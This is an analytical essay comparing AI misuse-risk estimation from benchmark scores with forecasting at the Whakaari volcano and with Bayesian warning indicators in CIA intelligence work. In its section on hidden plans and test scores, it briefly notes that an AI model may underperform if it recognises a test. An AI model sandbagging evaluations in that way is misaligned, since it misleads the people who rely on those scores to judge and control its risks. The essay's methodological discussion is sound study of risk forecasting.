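Scientists at GNS Science, a government research institute, first vote on an alert level for the Whakaari volcano, from 0 to 5, which describes what it is doing now. They then separately estimate the probability of an eruption over a stated period. GeoNet (2019), the institute's monitoring service, says it has used these estimates since early 2013 to make decisions about the safety of its own staff. Each expert's estimate has equal weight, and the published range typically runs from the median to the 84th percentile, so it leaves out the lower half of the estimates.

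On 2 December 2019 the panel gave an 8–14% chance of an eruption in the next four weeks. A week later, the volcano erupted while tourists were on the island, killing 22 people. GNS Science then updated its estimates, at first every day, to guide the recovery teams. Newshub's *'No-go zone'* (2019), GeoNet and Deligne (2019), in *Whakaari/White Island likelihood of future eruption*, reported these values:

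| Date | Chance of an eruption reaching beyond the vent | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2019 | 8–14% | 4 weeks |
| 11 December | 40–60% | 24 hours |
| 12 December | 50–60% | 24 hours |
| 15 December | 30–45% | 24 hours |
| 16 December | 30–40% | 24 hours |
| 20 December | 10–20% | 24 hours |
| 6 January 2020 | 1–2% | 24 hours |

The eruption doesn't prove the first forecast wrong, since events with a probability of 8–14% do happen. The panel had also recognized that the risk was above the four-week average, which was about 2% or 5% depending on which past eruptions one counts. But the choice of period could change how a reader saw the danger, since 8–14% spread evenly over 28 days is only 0.3–0.5% a day.

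The later forecasts were probably too high. Each day's figure takes into account that the previous days had been quiet, so the figures can be multiplied. Using the lower ends, and 40% for the two days missing from the table, the chance of no eruption from 11 to 16 December was

$$0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 \approx 5\%$$

No eruption occurred, which is evidence that the estimates were too high, although an outcome with a 5% chance can be bad luck and six days at one volcano are a small sample. Deligne acknowledged that the estimates might seem high. She explained that several hard-to-forecast processes could cause an eruption, and that uncertainty about them kept the estimate high. This reasoning is partly sound, because a volcano that may have magma near the surface is more dangerous than one that certainly doesn't. But people who feel they don't know also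 tend to move their answers towards 50%, which is very high for a single day. By Deligne's last planned update, in January, the estimate had fallen to 1–2%.

Researchers have since built an automated alternative that learns from ground vibrations at a single station. In a test on data from before the 2019 disaster, they chose the threshold for issuing a warning by weighing missed eruptions against time spent under warnings. At that threshold, warnings were in effect for 124 of 3,234 days and covered five of the six eruptions. The probability of an eruption in a 48-hour period was only 8% during a warning, though this was about 126 times the probability outside one. When the researchers replayed December 2019, which they had kept out of the training data, the system issued a warning 16 hours before the eruption.

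These results are promising, but the researchers already knew about the eruption when they designed the system. An earlier version gave three false alarms while running live for 18 months from February 2020, and no eruption occurred in that time. Nobody has fairly compared the system with the expert panel, because the two made forecasts for different periods. A researcher who helped review the available methods said in Newstalk ZB's *Will scientists be able to pick NZ's future volcanic eruptions* that scientists still don't know which methods are the most reliable before an eruption.

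### Where the comparison with AI scores stops

Volcanologists and AI risk modellers both set their thresholds or anchors by judgment, and both lack the outcome data needed to check their choices. But volcanic signals are physically linked to eruptions. The earthquakes that occur when rising magma breaks rock may be an early stage of an eruption. A high benchmark score shows only what somebody could do with the AI system in a cyberattack, whether or not anyone is planning one.

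Monitoring signals can miss an eruption even though they are physically linked to it. Hincks and colleagues mention two eruptions on the island of St Vincent, in 1971 and 1979, that had almost no recorded earthquakes beforehand. In 1971 the nearest seismometer was 30 km away, but in 1979 there were instruments on the volcano, and they recorded only faint tremor in the last 12 hours. Volcanologists still learn about the signals from each such failure by checking the recordings for what they missed.

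Volcanologists also find out sooner how good their forecasts are. Six quiet days would favour a forecaster who had said 10% each day over one who had said 40% by odds of 11 to 1, since (0.9/0.6)⁶ ≈ 11. Ten years without an epidemic would barely favour a yearly forecast of 0.3% over one of 1.5%. A panel that estimates daily or monthly attack rates could learn about as fast as the one at Whakaari, provided that somebody records the attacks, but a panel that estimates the probability of rare catastrophes can't learn that quickly.

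Finally, monitoring a volcano doesn't change its behaviour, whereas people who know which signs an analyst is watching for can hide them.

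## Warning indicators in intelligence analysis

People planning an attack usually try to hide it, but they still have to move and supply troops and issue orders. Around 1948, American intelligence agencies began listing the steps the Soviet Union might take before starting a war, so that analysts and information gatherers would know what to look for. Grabo (2002), in *Anticipating Surprise*, calls each step on these lists an *indicator*. She worked as a US intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980, mostly on warning of attack, and wrote the book in the early 1970s as a classified textbook. Her indicators are events, whereas SaferAI's are quantities such as test scores.

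### What goes on the list

Analysts compiling a list of warning indicators start with what any country must do before it attacks, then add what they know of the adversary's military doctrine and its behaviour in recent crises. A general heading such as mobilisation may become a dozen separate items. Even in a major crisis, an adversary takes only a small fraction of the steps on a long list, and intelligence agencies detect only some of those, so a mostly empty list is weak evidence that no attack is coming.

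The agencies once sorted the items by how long before an attack they should appear, but largely gave this up. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in early May and waited there for over three months. The Soviet Union made all its preparations for crushing the Hungarian revolt of 1956 in a few days.

Grabo thinks analysts may learn most from a list of indicators while writing it. In her experience, nobody has produced a warning just by ticking off items, partly because some indicators matter far more than others.

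### Likelihood ratios

An observation is evidence of a coming attack only if it is more likely when an attack is coming than when it isn't. The *likelihood ratio* measures the difference:

$$L = \frac{P(\text{indicator} \mid \text{attack})}{P(\text{indicator} \mid \text{no attack})}$$

In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick uses the odds form of Bayes' rule, in which the new odds of an attack equal the earlier odds times the likelihood ratio *L*. Zlotnick was a CIA analyst who took part in the agency's research on the method.

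Suppose that a large country is threatening a small neighbour and that analysts put the probability of an invasion at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. They might then see either of these invented indicators:

| Indicator | Chance if it will invade | Chance if it is only threatening | Likelihood ratio | Probability of invasion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troops move to the border | 95% | 85% | 1.1 | 11% |
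| Field hospitals stock fresh blood | 30% | 2% | 15 | 63% |

The troop movement is dramatic but barely changes the probability of invasion, because a country that only wants to frighten its neighbour would move troops too. Finding blood supplies is far stronger evidence. But if the analysts look for them and find none, the probability falls only from 10% to about 7%, because an invader would usually manage to hide them.

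### Evidence that repeats itself

Zlotnick explains why indicators often lose their value as a crisis nears its climax. "No invasion" can mean either a campaign of threats or no serious pressure at all. Once the threats begin, the second possibility is nearly ruled out, so troop movements become almost as likely without an invasion as with one.

The effect matters when analysts multiply ratios. Suppose that at the start they give a 10% chance to an invasion, 45% to a campaign of threats and 45% to neither:

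| | Invasion | Threats only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| Chance of harsh propaganda | 90% | 90% | 5% |
| Chance of troops at the border | 95% | 85% | 5% |

Taken alone, the propaganda has a likelihood ratio of 1.9 and the troops 2.1. Multiplying the starting odds by both ratios gives a 31% chance of invasion. The correct answer is 20%, because the propaganda has already ruled out most of the cases in which troops at the border would be surprising.

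Grabo gives troop buildups more weight as evidence than Zlotnick does. She argues that a very large military buildup is often the best single sign of intent, because states seldom pay for one without expecting to use it. The two views are compatible if analysts define the indicator narrowly enough. A government that is bluffing might station a few divisions near the border, but it has less reason to call up its reserves and move huge quantities of supplies.

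### Why warnings fail

Grabo estimates that things are fairly normal about 95% of the time, so an agency that reports every day that nothing unusual is happening will usually be right, even if it has received no information. Its record on ordinary days is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do before an attack.

False alarms make the rare true warning harder to believe. Hitler reportedly postponed his attack on Western Europe 29 times. Colonel Hans Oster, the deputy head of German counterintelligence, told the Dutch about nearly every planned date, including the final one, 10 May 1940. By then the Dutch had stopped heeding his warnings and did not alert their forces. If only about one warning in 30 comes true, any single warning is unlikely to be right, but alerting the army is still worthwhile if it costs less than a thirtieth of the damage it would prevent.

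The reports that preceded the Korean War had less value than Oster's. For at least a year, roughly one report a month had given a date for a North Korean attack. If such reports arrive every month whether or not an attack is coming, their likelihood ratio is close to 1. Grabo sees no reason why the report naming June 1950 deserved more weight than the others.

Grabo finds that the signs of an attack often become fewer as it gets closer, although many people expect the opposite. By then the attacker has already made the large, visible troop movements, and the final orders are easy to hide. The attacker can also easily change the date. Of 162 planned attacks in a collection she cites, about 44% started late and 5% started early.

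She also criticises colleagues who find a harmless explanation for every indication. Ten independent indications, each 1.5 times as likely before an attack as otherwise, would together multiply the odds by 58, but an analyst who explains each one away leaves the odds unchanged. The opposite mistake is common just after a failure. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia surprised them, some officials worried for a long time that Romania would be next, although there was almost no buildup of Soviet troops on its border.

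### The war of October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Israeli intelligence had watched Egyptian forces gather along the Suez Canal and Syrian forces mass opposite the Golan Heights. But Egypt had announced an exercise and had held others there before, so troops near the canal were likely whether or not Egypt planned to attack. Israel had also partly mobilised that spring in response to a threat of war, and no attack had come.

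The analysts began with a very low probability of war because they believed that Egypt would not fight until it had aircraft able to strike Israeli air bases, and that Syria would not fight alone. Just before the attack, the families of Soviet advisers hurriedly left both countries. An exercise doesn't explain such a departure, so the analysts should have treated it as much stronger evidence of war than the troops. Some analysts considered another explanation, a quarrel between Moscow and its Arab allies.

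In the early hours of 6 October, a well-placed source warned Israel that war would begin that day. The Israelis expected it around sunset, but it began at about two in the afternoon. They had plenty of indications, but they overestimated how well a military exercise explained all of them together.

### Bayes' theorem at the CIA

From 1967, CIA researchers tested whether analysts would do better if they judged each piece of evidence separately and a formula combined their judgments. The idea came partly from psychologists at the University of Michigan. In one of their experiments, which Zlotnick describes in *A Theorem for Prediction*, students read a scenario and stated how much more likely each event was before a war than in peacetime. When these ratios implied odds of 19 to 1 for war, the students typically gave overall odds of only 2 to 1, and when the ratios implied 19 to 1 for peace,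 they gave about 6 to 1.

The CIA's first such test described there replayed the months before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The analysis started from odds of 10 to 1 against the Soviet Union's shipping strategic missiles to Cuba. It then gave each event a likelihood ratio and a reliability rating, the probability that the reports of it were accurate. The rating served as an exponent:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times L^{\,r}$$

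A source reported a Cuban official's boast that Cuba would become the "buckle" in a belt of bases, like NATO's around the Soviet Union. The analysis rated this report 1.5 times as likely if missiles were coming as if they were not, and gave it a reliability of 0.5, so it multiplied the odds of missiles by 1.22. Signs of friction between Cuba and the Soviet Union were rated 1.2 times as likely if missiles were not coming, with a reliability of 0.8. They multiplied the odds by 0.86, so the two items together barely changed the odds.

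By mid-September the odds were 3 to 1 against missiles, in line with the official estimate of the time. They were even by the end of the first week of October, about a week before the Americans discovered the missiles. That would have been a useful warning, but the researchers did the exercise in 1967, when everyone knew the outcome. The result also depended on the starting odds. The evidence multiplied the odds of missiles by ten, so an analyst who had started at 100 to 1 against would still have been at 10 to 1 against in October.

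A major difficulty was deciding what counted as one item of evidence. By 1962, agents and refugees had made more than 200 reports of missiles in Cuba, and photographs had confirmed none of them. Zlotnick counted events rather than reports, and treated broadcasts on the same theme as one event. This prevented double counting but left few items, so the starting odds had even more influence. The reliability of sources was also hard to judge independently, because an analyst who thought the missiles implausible would tend to distrust anyone who claimed to have seen them.

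### A live test in 1969

A test on current events is fairer than a replay of past ones, because a replay can't remove hindsight. In August 1969, some intelligence officers feared that the Soviet Union would attack China within a month. Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* reports an experiment with six senior analysts from six CIA offices, whose initial probabilities of an attack ranged from 20% to 85%.

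Each week in September, the analysts gave a new probability directly. They also named the events that had influenced them, and the organisers merged these into one list. For each event on the list, every analyst estimated the probability that it had really happened, the probability of seeing it if an attack was coming, and the probability of seeing it if no attack was coming. A formula then used these estimates to update the analyst's probability from the previous week.

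For five of the six analysts, the calculated probabilities stayed below the direct ones, and were more accurate because no attack came. For the sixth, who had started at 85%, they were always higher and therefore less accurate. This is a weak test, because all six analysts were forecasting the same event, and a method that simply lowered every probability would have been more accurate for all six.

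The analysts disagreed about whether some of the listed events had occurred, and the organisers sometimes struggled to make the list complete without including events that depended on one another. Fisk thought the main benefit was the records, which showed, for instance, that one analyst considered the Soviet premier's visit to Peking irrelevant while another took it as a strong sign that there would be no war. Before the experiment, the analysts had simply accused each other of ignoring important facts.

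### Regular reports on the Middle East

The CIA's Office of Political Research later used the method in regular reports on three possible conflicts. It did so for the Middle East from autumn 1974 to June 1976. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes the routine. Analysts submitted evidence they considered relevant, a coordinator combined it into a list, and each analyst then rated the items alone. They chose between four possibilities for the next 30 days: no major hostilities, an attack planned by Syria, an attack planned by Israel, or an Egyptian plan to abandon its disengagement agreement.

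In one example, Israel's finance minister says that the economy is one of war and scarcity. An analyst estimates a 99% chance that he would say this if Israel were planning an attack on Syria and an 80% chance if it weren't, which raises the probability of an attack from 10% to 12%. Ten statements with the same ratio would raise it to 48% if they were independent, but only to about 12% if they all repeated one government message. Schweitzer asked analysts who saw an overlap between items to rate only one of them, so the result depended on which overlaps each analyst noticed.

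The reports ran into several other problems:

- *Old evidence.* The 30-day period kept moving forward, so evidence about last month's plans became less relevant. The office dropped older items and recalculated from the starting probabilities, which it updated from time to time.
- *Missing evidence.* News reports cover events, not their absence. The coordinator sometimes added a question about how likely it was that only the listed events would occur.
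- *Zeros.* If an analyst gave an event no chance under one hypothesis, that hypothesis stayed at zero whatever happened later.
- *Manipulation.* A few analysts adjusted their ratings to reach the total they wanted. The office stopped putting names on the calculated curves and gave the analysts a separate chart for their hunches.

The calculations moved towards "no hostilities" earlier than the analysts' intuition did, and no hostilities of the kinds studied occurred. Schweitzer acknowledges that the method's predictive value remained uncertain because it had never been tested on a case in which war broke out. Grabo considers the method useful mainly because it makes analysts examine the evidence more thoroughly. She doubts it would help with the timing of an attack or with deception.

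### How accurate analysts are

Mandel and Barnes (2014) later measured analysts' accuracy on a larger scale in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, scoring 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were good at telling which events would happen, senior analysts more so than junior ones. Their main fault was underconfidence, especially on harder questions and those more important to policy. Like the Michigan students, they drew weaker conclusions than they could have justified.

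Underconfidence is easy to correct when there are enough outcomes to measure it. If events that analysts call 80% likely happen 90% of the time, a reader can treat their 80% as 90%. Security experts who estimate criminals' success with a future AI system have no record of outcomes from which to make this correction. Good average accuracy over many forecasts also doesn't show that analysts can foresee a rare surprise attack.

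Many agencies teach the *analysis of competing hypotheses*, a simpler way of comparing explanations. Analysts draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, mark which pieces contradict which hypotheses, and favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the technique or not. Those who had learned it skipped some steps. The evidence that it reduced their bias towards a favoured hypothesis was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate.

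In a related experiment, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) found that analysts who used the technique were slightly less accurate than those who didn't. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts cut the average error by 61%. An AI risk panel could apply similar corrections with very little extra work, although averaging can't remove an error that all the experts share.

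### Hidden plans and test scores

An adversary who knows the indicators can hide them or stage false ones, for example by planting a false date for an attack. Developers who know which benchmark a risk estimate uses can also train their models on similar tasks, and a model may underperform if it recognises the test. But in SaferAI's scenarios, the experts are trying to predict the behaviour of criminals, who don't take the test and are mostly not the people with a reason to distort the score.

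Indicator lists also go out of date when an adversary changes its methods. American agencies first treated the Soviet Union and China as a single bloc in their lists, and later wrote separate ones. They revised the Soviet list after seeing how the invasion of Czechoslovakia unfolded. AI risk modellers could likewise update their choice of benchmarks after a well-documented attack, if investigators establish what the AI system contributed.

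In AI too, people will probably pay less attention to warnings after several models reach a worrying score and no harm follows. Some loss of concern is justified, because the absence of harm is evidence that the estimates were too high. But if experts gave each model only a 5% chance of causing harm, there was a 77% chance that five models would cause none, so that result should change the estimate very little.

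The CIA's analysts estimated P(indicator | attack) and P(indicator | no attack), while SaferAI's experts estimate a probability in the opposite direction, P(harm | indicator). When someone is looking for signs of a hidden plan, the analysts' probabilities are easier to estimate, because the person can consider one sign at a time and doesn't need to know how common attacks are. Somebody still has to supply the starting odds of an attack and decide which signs overlap.

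For benchmark scores, the direct question is easier. The reversed question would be, "If a criminal group gets its malware to work, how likely is it that its AI system can solve Frog WAF?" To answer it, an expert would need to know which AI systems criminals use and how many groups succeed without one. A score measures something that might help to cause an attack, rather than a symptom of one already under way.

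Zlotnick discusses a similar problem with President Kennedy's public warnings against putting missiles in Cuba. Kennedy hoped the warnings would prevent a shipment, but an analyst applying the formula mechanically might raise the odds of one, reasoning that Kennedy was more likely to give such warnings if missiles were coming. For evidence that may influence the outcome, Zlotnick suggests supposing that the odds were even before the evidence and asking what they would be after it. This is a direct question like SaferAI's, and the answer equals the likelihood ratio.

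The same conversion works for SaferAI's answers. In the pilot, the average probability for the hardest task was 58.2%, against a baseline of 25%, so AI multiplied the odds of success by 4.2. Applying the same multiplier to a step with an 80% baseline would give 94%, whereas adding the pilot's 33 percentage points would give an impossible 113%. The experts would also have to judge whether the multiplier stays the same from one step to another.

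Other evidence about AI misuse does resemble the signs of a hidden plan. Examples include AI-written code in captured malware and advertisements for hacking tools built on a particular model. Modellers could ask how likely each sign would be if criminals were already gaining a great deal from AI and if they weren't, then use the answers to check the estimates based on capability scores.
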